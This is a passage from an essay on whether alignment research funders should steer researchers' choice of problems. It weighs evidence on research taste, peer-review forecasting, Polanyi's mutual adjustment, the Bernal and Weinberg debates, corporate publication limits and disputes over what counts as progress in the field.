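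Agreement is not accuracy, however. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two researchers each find it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two researchers make independent mistakes, agreement of 77% implies that each is right about 87% of the time. But researchers who trained at the same few places probably don't make independent mistakes. If they all liked proposals about deceptive models, for example, they would agree even if those proposals were no more likely to work. TASTE can't show whether researchers agree because they judge well or because they share preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals.

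Another objection is that the judges had little time. They had 90 minutes to read and score fifteen proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The low agreement before filtering may therefore reflect haste more than differences in taste. Some of the judges were also reading outside their own area, and because a machine wrote the proposals, no judge could know anything about the group that would do the work. A researcher deciding what to do next has months of thought and all the local knowledge that TASTE leaves out. The judges were more like a busy programme officer with a stack of applications, so their poor agreement is mainly a warning about choosing research that way.

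### What the models' scores add

The best AI model on the benchmark, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. The other models were statistically no better than chance. Each score had a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

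This may be another instance of Collins's result. Models train on much of what alignment researchers have published, so if research taste were in the published record, a model should have learned it. Models that did very well on other tests did poorly on this one, which fits the idea that a lot of taste never gets written down.

The models' scores may also have more ordinary explanations. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, which the researchers had instructions to ignore. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same question. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals were written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, fairly close to the researchers' figure. Changing the order of the two proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities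 by up to 25 points. With only 92 pairs and noisy labels, the scores are weak evidence about what people can or can't put into words.

Models do much better on a related task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave each participant a fixed problem in AI development and let them choose one experiment after another, while a separate AI agent did all the coding. It scored them by how little computing time they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the level of the best human attempt with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The 24 human experts had recent experience at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two tried each of the eight tasks.

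So taste in experiments makes a measurable difference to results, and a machine can learn at least some of it. People and models can also exercise it entirely through written instructions, since neither touched the code. But the tasks had quick, clear scores, and the participants didn't choose the problems. TasteVal's setup therefore resembles an arrangement in which a funder sets the problem and leaves the experiments to the researcher, and its results don't show who should set the problem.

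### Forecasts against results

Evidence on whether experts can tell in advance which projects will do well has to come from outside alignment. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2008. Panels of scientists had scored every application. Among the funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. This held after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution, career stage and degrees, so the panels were doing more than rewarding famous names. *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, in Science News, reports that grants scored ten points worse were also 19% less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent. It quotes the economist Lars Lefgren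 as saying that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

Better-scored grants are more productive on average, but productivity varies widely among grants with similar scores. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalyzed the same data, looking at the 102,740 grants with scores in the top fifth. Among those grants, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If scores and productivity are treated as bell curves, the better-scored of two such grants would turn out more productive roughly 53% of the time. The two analyses are compatible, because a small average difference can be real across 100,000 grants and still be nearly useless for choosing between two of them.

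The re-analysis is a little unfair to the panels, because it leaves out most of the applications they had to judge. They may be much better at separating the top fifth from the rest than at ranking within it, and nobody can observe what the rejected projects would have produced with the money. Citations are also a debatable measure of success. Slides from a 2015 briefing on Li and Agha's study (COSSA, 2015) mention other measures, including patents and treatments that save the most years of healthy life. Alignment has no measure comparable to years of healthy life, and a panel that predicted citations perfectly might still be bad at predicting which work makes AI safer.

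Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, came closer to AI research and had people carry out the ideas, which is much rarer. The ideas were about language models and came from an earlier study, where reviewers had scored proposals written by human experts or an AI model. They randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews. Six of the projects were about safety.

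Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI ones scored higher overall, averaging 5.4 out of 10 against 4.6 for the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The reversal could be chance, but the larger fall for the AI ideas was statistically significant. The AI ideas lost almost two points on expected effectiveness, while the human ideas hardly changed.

That last result doesn't establish that reviewers can judge human ideas well, because an average can stay stable while some ideas do far better than expected and others far worse. When Si and colleagues compared scores for the same idea before and after execution, they found only weak correlations in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to score lower than the others afterwards. Some of the mismatch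 is just disagreement between people, since the scores after execution are still opinions and came from different reviewers. Even so, a hundred hours of work changed reviewers' assessments a lot, and a proposal can't contain what that work revealed.

### Whom weak foresight hurts

If a panel of experienced reviewers can barely predict which of several good proposals will succeed, a foundation that wants to choose problems in detail gains little from having the panel rank them. Poor prediction matters less when the foundation makes many grants. A preference that improves results by a few percent is worth having across a thousand grants, and over a billion dollars it would easily pay for the panel. An individual researcher, who works on perhaps ten projects in a decade, would hardly notice the same advantage.

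Weak foresight could hurt the researcher's case just as badly, because that case assumes researchers know something about tractability that the funder doesn't. If they can't foresee results either, letting them choose is no better or worse than drawing lots. None of these studies tests that assumption directly. The judges in TASTE and the health panels were judging other people's projects, and Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random so that nobody could pick one that suited them. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the match between person and problem that the argument for delegation relies on.

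There is some reason to expect researchers to do better on their own work, since they know more about it. There is also reason to expect them to do worse, because people get attached to their ideas, and their careers may depend on a method that isn't working. I would guess that the first effect is larger over the next few weeks and the second over the next few years, but

 that is only a guess.

Researchers also see results before funders do, an advantage that doesn't depend on foresight. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the person doing the work would have learned well before the hundredth hour that an idea was failing. Someone who is free to stop can recover from a bad forecast, whereas a foundation that has fixed a topic for two years is stuck with its mistake until the grant runs out. Funders can get some of this benefit from short grants, or from broad ones that let people switch topics.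 Weak foresight is therefore mainly an argument against early commitments, and it applies equally to a foundation and to a researcher who has promised a supervisor three more years of work on sparse autoencoders.

A funder could test the disputed assumption fairly cheaply. AISI, which has funded 60 projects, could ask each group and an outside panel to forecast which parts of the group's work will succeed, at the start and again after three months, and then compare the forecasts with the results. If the groups did no better than the panel even at three months, their local knowledge would be a poor reason for leaving the choice to them. The funder would have a good reason to let groups change direction without asking if they became much more accurate than the panel between the first forecast and the second.

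## Polanyi's argument that researchers coordinate themselves

A research group may know when to drop a failing method and still move to a problem that five other groups have just taken up. In Hayek's market, a falling price would discourage that move, but research results have no price. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) argued that scientists can coordinate without prices because they see each other's results.

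Polanyi thought that scientists who choose their own problems cooperate closely, even though they may seem to work separately. His test was to imagine isolating the members of a group from one another. People shelling peas in separate rooms would shell as many as before, and a chess team in separate rooms would win as many games. Isolated scientists would carry on for a while with the problems they already had, but then they would run out of good ones, because new problems come largely from other people's findings. Polanyi concluded that scientists' work is coordinated, and he called this coordination mutual adjustment, meaning that each scientist adjusts to the results the others have achieved so far.

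### The jigsaw puzzle

Dividing the pieces of a very large jigsaw puzzle equally among many helpers, each working alone, would be a poor way to finish it quickly, because hardly any of the pieces in one person's share would fit together. The method works for shelling peas because each pea can be shelled independently of the others. It could work for a puzzle only if whoever divided the pieces knew which ones belonged together, and that person would already know much of the picture.

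Giving every helper a copy of the whole puzzle solves this problem but wastes nearly all the labour, because each has to find what the others have found. Polanyi thought such a team would do little better than its best member working alone. Laboratories that don't share their results with one another are in much the same position.

The helpers do far better when they can see one another work. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. Polanyi imagined each helper watching one part of what has been assembled and a particular set of pieces, so that the person best placed to take a step usually takes it. This divides the labour without anyone assigning it, and the division can change with every piece.

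Polanyi then imagines a single authority directing the helpers. They stop acting on their own initiative, and the team notices opportunities only as fast as one person can. He concludes that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

In *Science and Liberalism*, an essay on Polanyi's dispute with the advocates of planned science, Fehér objects that the puzzle shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. This is only partly right, because Polanyi does give a reason to expect harm, which is that every decision has to pass through one person. But that reason applies only to a director who decides about every piece. Most research funders are more like someone who walks past once an hour and mentions that nobody is working on the bottom left corner, which doesn't take away anyone's initiative.

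The puzzle is also an unusually easy case of coordination, because a piece either fits or doesn't, everyone can see whether it does, and all the pieces belong to one picture. Fehér points out that the analogy works only if the findings of science fit together logically in the same way.

Polanyi also claimed that independent scientists form the most efficient possible organisation, so long as each makes the best contribution they can and nobody else could improve on it without abandoning their own problem, at an overall loss. This assumes that if no one can improve the result by switching problems alone, no group can improve it by switching together. Suppose six helpers are working on the sky of a jigsaw, and each places one piece a minute. Three people working together on the harbour would place ten pieces a minute, but one or two would place none. Moving alone would only slow the group down,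 so all six stay with the sky and place six pieces a minute, when three on each part would place thirteen.

They could talk to each other, as scientists do, but mutual adjustment consists of reacting to pieces that somebody has already placed, and nobody has placed any in the harbour. The mechanism therefore draws people readily to a problem that has begun to yield but poorly to one that nobody has started.

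### The market as a special case

Polanyi described the market as a special case of mutual adjustment, in which people respond to prices, while scientists respond to published results. The lack of prices in research therefore does not by itself undermine his argument. But coordination among scientists then depends on publication, and if a group abandons a method without reporting it, other groups cannot respond. Polanyi recognized this and made "unhindered publicity" of results a condition of coordination.

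Prices also give people a reason to economise. In Polanyi's account, scientists economise too, by trying not to waste their ability. They look for problems that are neither so easy that they use only part of their talent nor so hard that all of it is wasted. Polanyi thought a scientist's excitement was a good guide to which problems to choose. He warned against choosing a problem to keep equipment and assistants busy, because leaving some of them idle is worthwhile if it leads to something deeper.

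Scientists use professional standards, rather than money, to judge which problems are deep. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, sees an unresolved tension between Polanyi's view of science as a marketplace and his view of it as a traditional community. A scientist with an odd idea needs other scientists' approval to get a post, a grant and a place in a journal, whereas a shopper can buy whatever they like without anyone's approval.

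### An opinion that no single person holds

Polanyi used "scientific opinion" to mean the shared judgment of merit that controls these decisions. Scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, its value (its accuracy, its importance for the rest of science and the interest of its subject) and its originality. Polanyi thought science needed the tension between originality, which rewards dissent, and the other two criteria, which favour conformity.

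Polanyi's example of plausibility is a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947. They seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing astonishing amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring them. Scientific opinion is sometimes wrong, though, and Hartl gives an example from Polanyi's own work in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*. Scientists rejected his theory of adsorption, which deals with how molecules stick to surfaces, and although it later turned out to be true, he said he had no complaint.

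No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but Polanyi argued that scientists can still share an opinion about all of it because each can judge work somewhat beyond their own specialty, and these areas overlap. In AI research, someone who proves theorems about learning may be able to judge some work on the internals of models. A specialist in those internals can judge work on lie detectors, and someone who builds lie detectors can judge work on monitoring AI agents. The theorist and the monitoring specialist may not understand each other's papers, but a chain of people who understand their neighbours' work connects them. Each person trusts judgments about distant fields at second hand, and the shared opinion exists only as thousands of fragments held by different people.

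Polanyi believed that such chains produce uniform standards "all the way from astronomy to medicine". He measured nothing, and agreement could fade along a chain. If the judgments of neighbouring fields correlate at 0.9, and each field learns about distant ones only through its neighbours, then fields seven links apart correlate at

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Real fields have many routes between them, so the loss is probably smaller, but the essay offers no evidence of how much smaller.

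Even perfect agreement among scientists wouldn't show that their opinion was any good. Hartl reports the philosopher Imre Lakatos's objection that a scientific community can agree while its field degenerates. If scientists' own unexplained judgments are the only test of progress, outsiders, including funders, can't tell a healthy field from one whose members merely admire each other.

### What Polanyi lets funders do

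In his essay, Polanyi argued against directing research and also explained how to fund it well. He wanted funders to take money away from areas where it yields little scientific merit and give it to the "growing points", where more money would bring more valuable work. He said they should favor the most promising scientists and subjects, as scientific opinion judges them.

This is again the rule of equal returns on the last dollar, with the returns valued by scientific opinion. Polanyi reasoned that if journals in one branch of science accept much weaker papers than journals in another, too much effort is going into the first branch. In a footnote he suggested that governments could use the same kind of network to compare any public purposes that have no price.

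Polanyi doesn't mind whether the money is public or private, or whether it comes from a few sources or many, whereas Hayek wanted many independent funders. On Polanyi's view, Coefficient Giving's large share of alignment funding would be harmless so long as Coefficient Giving followed the researchers' collective judgment.

A funder who followed scientific opinion would be delegating to researchers as a body, which may not feel like delegation to an individual researcher. Somebody with an unfashionable idea gets no more money from such a funder than from one with a rigid plan. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion may suppress original work for a time, but thought science had to accept that risk to keep out cranks. He also said the benefits of his rule depend on how well scientific opinion judges merit and prospects. Experienced alignment researchers agreed about ordinary proposals roughly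 as often as chance would predict, so a funder in that field may find little shared opinion to follow.

### The Royal Society's lists of neglected subjects

Polanyi's main evidence against central coordination was an episode in which he took part. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on government money for British universities, sent the Royal Society a memorandum called "The Balanced Development of Science in the United Kingdom", signed by Sir Charles Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist. The memorandum said that universities were failing to coordinate how they took up "rare" subjects, which need expert study at only a few places or even one. It also said that universities might be following fashion when they filled posts, so that some important subjects got less attention than minor ones. The Grants Committee asked the Society's Sectional Committees,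 which covered the main divisions of science, to list the subjects that deserved preference. It would use these lists, and later updates, to keep science in balance.

A report that the Society sent to committee members agreed that coordination was "haphazard" and backed regular surveys, probably every year.

Polanyi, professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, thought the request pointless at best, and wrote to Sir Alfred Egerton, one of the Society's secretaries. He argued that a university should normally fill a vacant chair with the most eminent person it could attract. Manchester's chair of physics had gone in turn to Schuster, Rutherford, W. L. Bragg and Blackett, who represented spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, all rare subjects at the time. Polanyi wrote that Manchester would have been wrong to prefer a neglected subject that had produced nobody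 as good.

The committees met anyway. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it so vague and trivial that he told the committee's chairman he would not support it at his own university. Other chairmen were coming to think that science would balance itself if universities simply appointed the most distinguished people, though some members still feared that everyone would crowd into fashionable subjects. Darwin called the reports "rather disappointing". After a year the Society ended the exercise with a letter to the heads of the universities, which picked out seven proposals for new schools of research but didn't explain how these should fit in with existing work. The chemistry committee had recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi.

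Polanyi drew the sweeping conclusion that no central authority can do better than letting promising new fields emerge by themselves. He wrote that the Royal Society had now demonstrated this, and he likened it to the major principles of physics, most of which, he said, rest on recognising that something is impossible.

One failed exercise can't prove that such planning is impossible. Physicists think perpetual motion is impossible because many people have failed to achieve it and because a well-tested theory explains why. The Royal Society tried for a year, and the universities were free to ignore its letter, so the negligible effect is evidence about unfunded advice. If the Society had offered to pay for seven new schools, it would presumably have got some of them. Polanyi wasn't neutral either, having opposed the plan from the start, and he doesn't discuss whether any of the listed subjects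 later proved important. He even allowed that universities might sometimes need to depart from his rule, which is odd if such planning is impossible.

The vagueness of the lists is stronger evidence for Polanyi's argument than their weak effect. Some of the country's best scientists tried to name neglected subjects, and the results disappointed even the man who had asked for them. This should worry anyone who draws up such lists for alignment today. But committees also write vague documents when each member is protecting their own subject, and Polanyi's account doesn't rule out that explanation.

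The Manchester chairs are weak evidence for a different reason: they show a university taking up new subjects that already had outstanding people. A subject without such people gets no chair, so it trains few students and is slow to produce anyone outstanding. A funder following Polanyi's rule would support a subject that is already growing but would have no reason to help one start.

In July 1946 the universities' own leaders, the Committee of Vice-Chancellors, said they would welcome more government guidance to ensure that universities met the whole range of national needs. Polanyi reports that this declaration changed nothing and that he never heard anyone at Manchester mention it. But he concedes that universities were competing more and more for the Treasury's approval, and that this competition largely set the framework within which they worked. So the Treasury, as their main funder,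 still influenced universities a good deal, even though nobody was following a plan.

### Applied research and emergencies

Polanyi left "the vast amount of scientific work" in industrial and governmental laboratories out of his argument. So he wasn't writing about places like the AI companies and government institutes where a lot of alignment research happens.

The exclusion rests on a distinction Polanyi drew in earlier writings. Fehér explains that Polanyi separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which serves practical ends and which outsiders may direct without harm. In pure science, each advance builds on the same basic ideas, as in four centuries of mechanics. Inventions in applied science, such as the candle, the gas burner and the light bulb, can share a purpose but almost no principles. Fehér considers this distinction the argument's strongest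 premise and complains that Polanyi supports it only with examples.

The distinction between pure and applied research makes Polanyi's argument awkward to apply to alignment. Donors fund alignment research for a practical end, which is to make AI safe. If the research counts as applied, Polanyi has little objection to directing it. If it counts as pure, the donors are trying to guide science towards a public benefit, an aim that Polanyi called "impossible and indeed nonsensical", and they should expect safety only as an accidental by-product. Most alignment research probably falls somewhere between a theorem about how learning systems generalise, which looks fairly pure, and a test for deception in next month's model, which looks thoroughly applied.

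Polanyi thought the practical benefits of research were too unpredictable to aim for, and he gave a failure of his own as an example. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme, where someone asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Nobody could have steered the young Einstein towards nuclear energy, but the bomb came from a huge directed programme, which started once physicists had good reason to think a bomb was possible. The story therefore supports leaving scientists free in the early stages of research, but it offers little evidence about whether to direct them once an application looks possible.

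Polanyi also conceded that "emergencies may arise" in which scientists all willingly turn to work that the public needs. He gave this a single sentence and didn't explain what counts as an emergency or who declares one. Because he wrote "willingly", the concession gives a funder no authority to direct people who would rather do something else. Some people would call alignment such an emergency. Even if they are right and every researcher volunteers, somebody still has to work out what the tasks are.

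### Bernal's case for planned science

J. D. Bernal, an Irish-born crystallographer and communist, was Polanyi's best-known opponent. In his essay *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger and most disease persisted only because of outdated political and economic systems. He believed science could do far more against such evils if society supported it for that purpose, and wrote that starving useful research of money was "but one step removed from the starving of man". In a 1939 book of the same name, Bernal made usefulness the central objective of science and praised the Soviet Union as a state that had grasped this, as Pielke (2014) recounts in *In Retrospect*.

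Bernal didn't want officials telling scientists what to do at the bench. He wrote that in science "not orders, but advice" determines action, and that each person's work depends on what colleagues and predecessors have done. This is very close to Polanyi's idea of mutual adjustment. Bernal and Polanyi disagreed mainly about whether scientists should serve a purpose that society had consciously chosen.

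Polanyi's first answer was that nobody can foresee enough to plan. Fehér quotes an earlier version, in which Polanyi held that no committee of scientists, however distinguished, could forecast progress beyond the "routine extension of the existing system". This is persuasive about discoveries but less so about needs, since a society can know that it wants a cure for tuberculosis without knowing where the cure will come from.

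Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935, and *Michael Polanyi and Early Neoliberalism* (Beddeleem, 2019) describes how the visit drew him into the argument over planning. The Soviet authorities rejected genetics on ideological grounds and promoted the doubtful theories of Trofim Lysenko, while the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov went to prison and probably died there. Lysenko's career is poor evidence against a foundation choosing which questions to fund, because that is much milder than a government deciding which answers are true.

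Other branches of Soviet science did well. Polanyi's explanation was that Soviet physicists and mathematicians ignored the detailed research plans and worked much as their Western colleagues did. Hartl thinks this merely restates Polanyi's position, and that a defender of planning could just as easily credit the plans. Deciding between the two explanations would require evidence of how closely laboratories followed their plans. If Polanyi was right, the Soviet successes are not evidence for planning, but they also don't show what happens when somebody carries out a sensible plan.

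Polanyi and Hayek were allies against planned science, so their agreement shouldn't be counted as independent support. Beddeleem describes how they worked together and how Hayek joined the Society for Freedom in Science, which Polanyi had helped set up in 1941. John Jewkes, whose book on inventions Hayek used as evidence, was a friend of Polanyi's at Manchester and a fervent opponent of planning.

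By 1962 Polanyi believed that the movements to guide science had "all petered out", which may have been true of British university laboratories but was not true of governments. The New York Review of Books credits Bernal's book with foreseeing in detail the administrative techniques that most industrialised nations were using to direct science by the mid-1950s. Pielke finds that Bernal's views are accepted across the political spectrum. In a 2011 report, a conservative Republican senator demanded that American research serve social objectives, and Pielke traces that report to Bernal's views. In 1949 a reviewer of Bernal's essays in The Spectator suggested that freedom and organisation in science raise "delicate questions of degree", which generalities can't settle.

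### Weinberg's standards from outside

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, raised an objection that is harder to answer than Bernal's and doesn't depend on socialism. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, first published in 1963, Weinberg (1964) argued that science will eventually need more resources than society can give it, so somebody will have to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography.

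Weinberg distinguished internal from external criteria. Internal criteria concern how good the work is, including whether the field is ripe for progress and its people are competent. External criteria concern why anyone should want the work done. They include a field's value for technology and human welfare, and its scientific merit, which Weinberg measured by how much it helps neighbouring fields. He gave the external criteria more weight. Scientists can answer the internal questions about their own field, but they are badly placed to say why it deserves money more than another field does.

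Weinberg's view of high-energy physics shows most clearly how he differed from Polanyi. He granted that the field had the best people and plenty of interesting problems, so a funder who looked for promising scientists and subjects would presumably have funded it generously. Weinberg rated it low because he thought it had little bearing on the other sciences and essentially none on human welfare, and took brilliant people whom other fields needed.

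Polanyi's essay came out the year before Weinberg's but offers a partial answer to it, because Polanyi thought that overlapping competences already let scientists compare distant fields. This goes some way towards meeting Weinberg's criterion of scientific merit, since scientists in neighbouring fields can judge how much a field helps their own. It doesn't help with human welfare, and on this point Weinberg was right, because even a long chain of scientists with overlapping competences has no special knowledge of how much the public should value a cure or a safe AI system.

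However, applying external criteria takes knowledge of the field, and the people who have that knowledge usually have an interest in the answer. In Weisskopf and Weinberg (1964), *Two open letters*, Victor Weisskopf of the physics laboratory CERN accepted all three external criteria but not Weinberg's conclusion from them about high-energy physics. Weinberg had given very high marks to his own field, nuclear energy, and Weisskopf also judged his own field favorably.

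In a second article, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same goal, not with unrelated science. A donor who wants safe AI would then compare a grant for alignment research with, for example, a grant for work on regulation. The researchers could still choose their own experiments, but they couldn't decide alone how much of the donor's money should go to research.

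### An idealised republic

Pielke, who assigned Polanyi's essay to graduate students for years, argued in June 2026 that it is utopian. In his reading, Polanyi assumed that governments would pay for basic research and otherwise leave scientists alone. To the extent that they did, it was because of postwar politics, especially the Cold War, which put science beyond political attack in the United States, and those conditions no longer exist. Thorpe similarly thinks that Polanyi's mixture of tradition and free market seemed plausible because of conditions in postwar Britain, including surviving habits of deference.

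This history explains why governments once trusted scientists to run their own affairs. It doesn't show whether scientists coordinate well when they have that freedom, which a private foundation can give its grantees whatever the politics of the day. Pielke's remarks about speed are more troubling for alignment. He observes that oversight designed for research lasting several years becomes irrelevant when companies deploy new technology within months. Scientific opinion can be slow too. Polanyi noted that quantum theory took eleven years to win final acceptance, and he could tolerate the delay for the sake of sound judgment because the theory was just as true in 1911 as in 1900. An alignment method that took that long to win acceptance might be adopted well after the systems it was meant to make safe had been deployed.

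## Whether alignment research can coordinate itself

Mutual adjustment depends on conditions that Polanyi could mostly take for granted in the university science of 1962. Scientists have to see one another's results, judge them by roughly the same standards, and find out fairly soon who was right. Polanyi's scientists also had the time this takes, and they pursued science for its own sake. Alignment research falls short on all of these conditions, but some of the shortfalls would hamper a director of research just as badly.

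### Results that stay inside companies

A lot of alignment research happens inside AI companies, which decide how much of it anyone else sees. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. By this account, the review also affected which projects people started, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company won't clear.

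Not starting a study damages mutual adjustment more than delaying or suppressing its results, because other researchers then have nothing to learn from. A delayed result eventually reaches the people who need it, and a researcher who changes jobs may pass on the gist of a suppressed one.

Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, made a similar complaint openly when leaving Google DeepMind after seven years. Carlini studies the security of AI models, and wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that publishing had meant forcing them through regardless of the rules. Carlini moved to Anthropic, where people seemed to agree that safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage and that they should publish research on it. (Carlini admits to having received some special treatment there, and advises readers never to trust a company completely.)

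A month later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

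Companies have also been late with safety documents for their products. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a six-page model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model, three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that OpenAI published the equivalent document for Deep Research weeks after its release. A three-week delay would hardly change anyone's choice of research problem, though, so these cases are better evidence about whether companies keep their promises than about whether researchers can coordinate.

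None of these accounts describes a company hiding an alignment method that works. But outsiders would be unlikely to hear of such a case, so the absence of known cases isn't very reassuring.

Researchers also learn from each other in conversation, and companies can discourage that too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal until then, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outsiders. The company defended the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Whether or not the dismissals were justified, people who can't tell which conversations their employer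 allows will probably have fewer of those conversations.

Alignment researchers' published work reaches their colleagues very quickly. They post papers on preprint servers without waiting for peer review, and some post first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where discussion starts almost at once. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Unpublished findings presumably circulate as well, since most safety researchers around San Francisco have close friends or colleagues at the leading companies, but this is much less help to researchers elsewhere, such as a mathematician in Warsaw.

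Secrecy therefore weakens the case against steering, but it adds little to the case for it. A foundation or ministry sees no more of a company's unpublished work than outside researchers do. A manager inside the company sees more, but only of that company's work. A funder could make open publication a condition of its grants and still let researchers choose their problems.

### Disagreement about what counts as progress

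Seeing a result helps only people who can judge its quality. Scientific opinion, in Polanyi's sense, requires specialists in neighbouring areas to roughly agree about merit, and in a young field they may not yet agree.

John Wentworth thinks most of the field misjudges its own progress. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he accuses the large majority of AI safety researchers of "streetlighting", after the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. His main explanation is selection. Suppose Alice and Bob both enter the field on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, getting a model to report what it knows even when the visible evidence is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for governance work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against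 each other before a judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most people end up on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth also describes the habit of sliding off hard problems as a reflex, for which people find a justification afterwards.

Wentworth uses debate to illustrate false progress, which is a highly contested example. Geoffrey Irving has made theoretical contributions to debate, and Resolution plans to develop it, along with other methods, using the largest AI safety grant from Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest philanthropic funder.

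Commenters on the post disagreed widely about how much of the field's work is useful. One critic guessed that more than 90% of the money given for preventing an AI catastrophe goes to people who don't seriously claim to be doing research that would plausibly help, but admitted the figure needed a source. Another commenter thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the big problem. Both could be right if they know different people, but they seem more likely to be applying different standards.

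A reader who later reviewed the post judged it unhelpful on the whole, and wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". This defence should appeal to anyone who wants researchers left free, because local knowledge is supposed to help them choose tractable problems. It works if solving those problems eventually helps with the hard ones, but Wentworth doesn't believe it does, at least for most current work.

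People with very different standards can still recognise some of the same alignment work as good. This is roughly what Polanyi's overlapping competences require, though the overlap in alignment is much smaller than he supposed it was in established sciences. When a commenter defended interpretability, Wentworth agreed that it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. The same commenter listed four other promising areas, including the study of why neural networks generalise as they do. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning systems much smarter than people, but then made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn that Resolution also pursues.

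Wentworth's *The Median Researcher Problem* (2024) gives a more general reason to distrust scientific opinion. It argues that the ideas that spread through a field are mostly those that roughly average researchers find convincing, because those researchers do most of the spreading. If most psychologists have a poor grasp of statistics, bad studies will flourish even though the best psychologists can see what is wrong with them. Wentworth had applied the same reasoning to alignment in the 2023 discussion of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. He argued that if a government put $100 billion into the field, people doing useless work would soon make up more than 90% of it, and their standards would then come to decide who got grants. A funder who followed Polanyi's advice to defer to scientific opinion would then be deferring to the people doing useless work.

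Several replies to the 2024 post weaken this argument. One commenter thought influence was far more concentrated than Wentworth assumed, and another thought the heads of laboratories mattered more than the median researcher. A third recalled talking to a researcher before psychology's replication failures became widely known. The researcher knew the work was unsound but saw no way to change how the field operated, which sounds more like a problem of incentives than of competence.

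The most helpful reply is that average researchers can mislead a field only in fields where recognising good research requires the ability to do it. A median engineer, for example, may be unable to design the best machine, but can see that it works and will copy whoever built it. If that is right, poor shared standards do the most harm in fields where feedback is also poor.

Wentworth's 2024 post on the field recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who can see how to start on the hard problems, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the present one. The post doesn't propose a director as the remedy. A funder who paid for the new community would steer to some extent by choosing its members, but would let them choose the problems. But a separate community would have fewer members who understand the neighbouring work, and Polanyi's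 chain of overlapping judgments depends on such people.

### Learning too late whether a method works

People can see whether a jigsaw piece fits, but researchers may learn whether an alignment method works on far more capable systems only when it is too late to replace it. In the 2023 discussion, Wentworth contrasted this with cancer research, where clinical trials eventually show which treatments help, however much bad work researchers produce. Alignment has no such test, and Wentworth argued that feedback is worst where the danger is greatest, since people don't especially need research to stop the failures they can see coming.

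Some alignment research does get quick feedback. Another participant gave interpretability and experiments on AI agents as examples. A researcher whose lie detector misses an obvious lie will know the same day. Mutual adjustment should work fairly well for this kind of research. Wentworth accepted that it can provide a foundation for the hard parts, but worried that the whole field would drift towards it.

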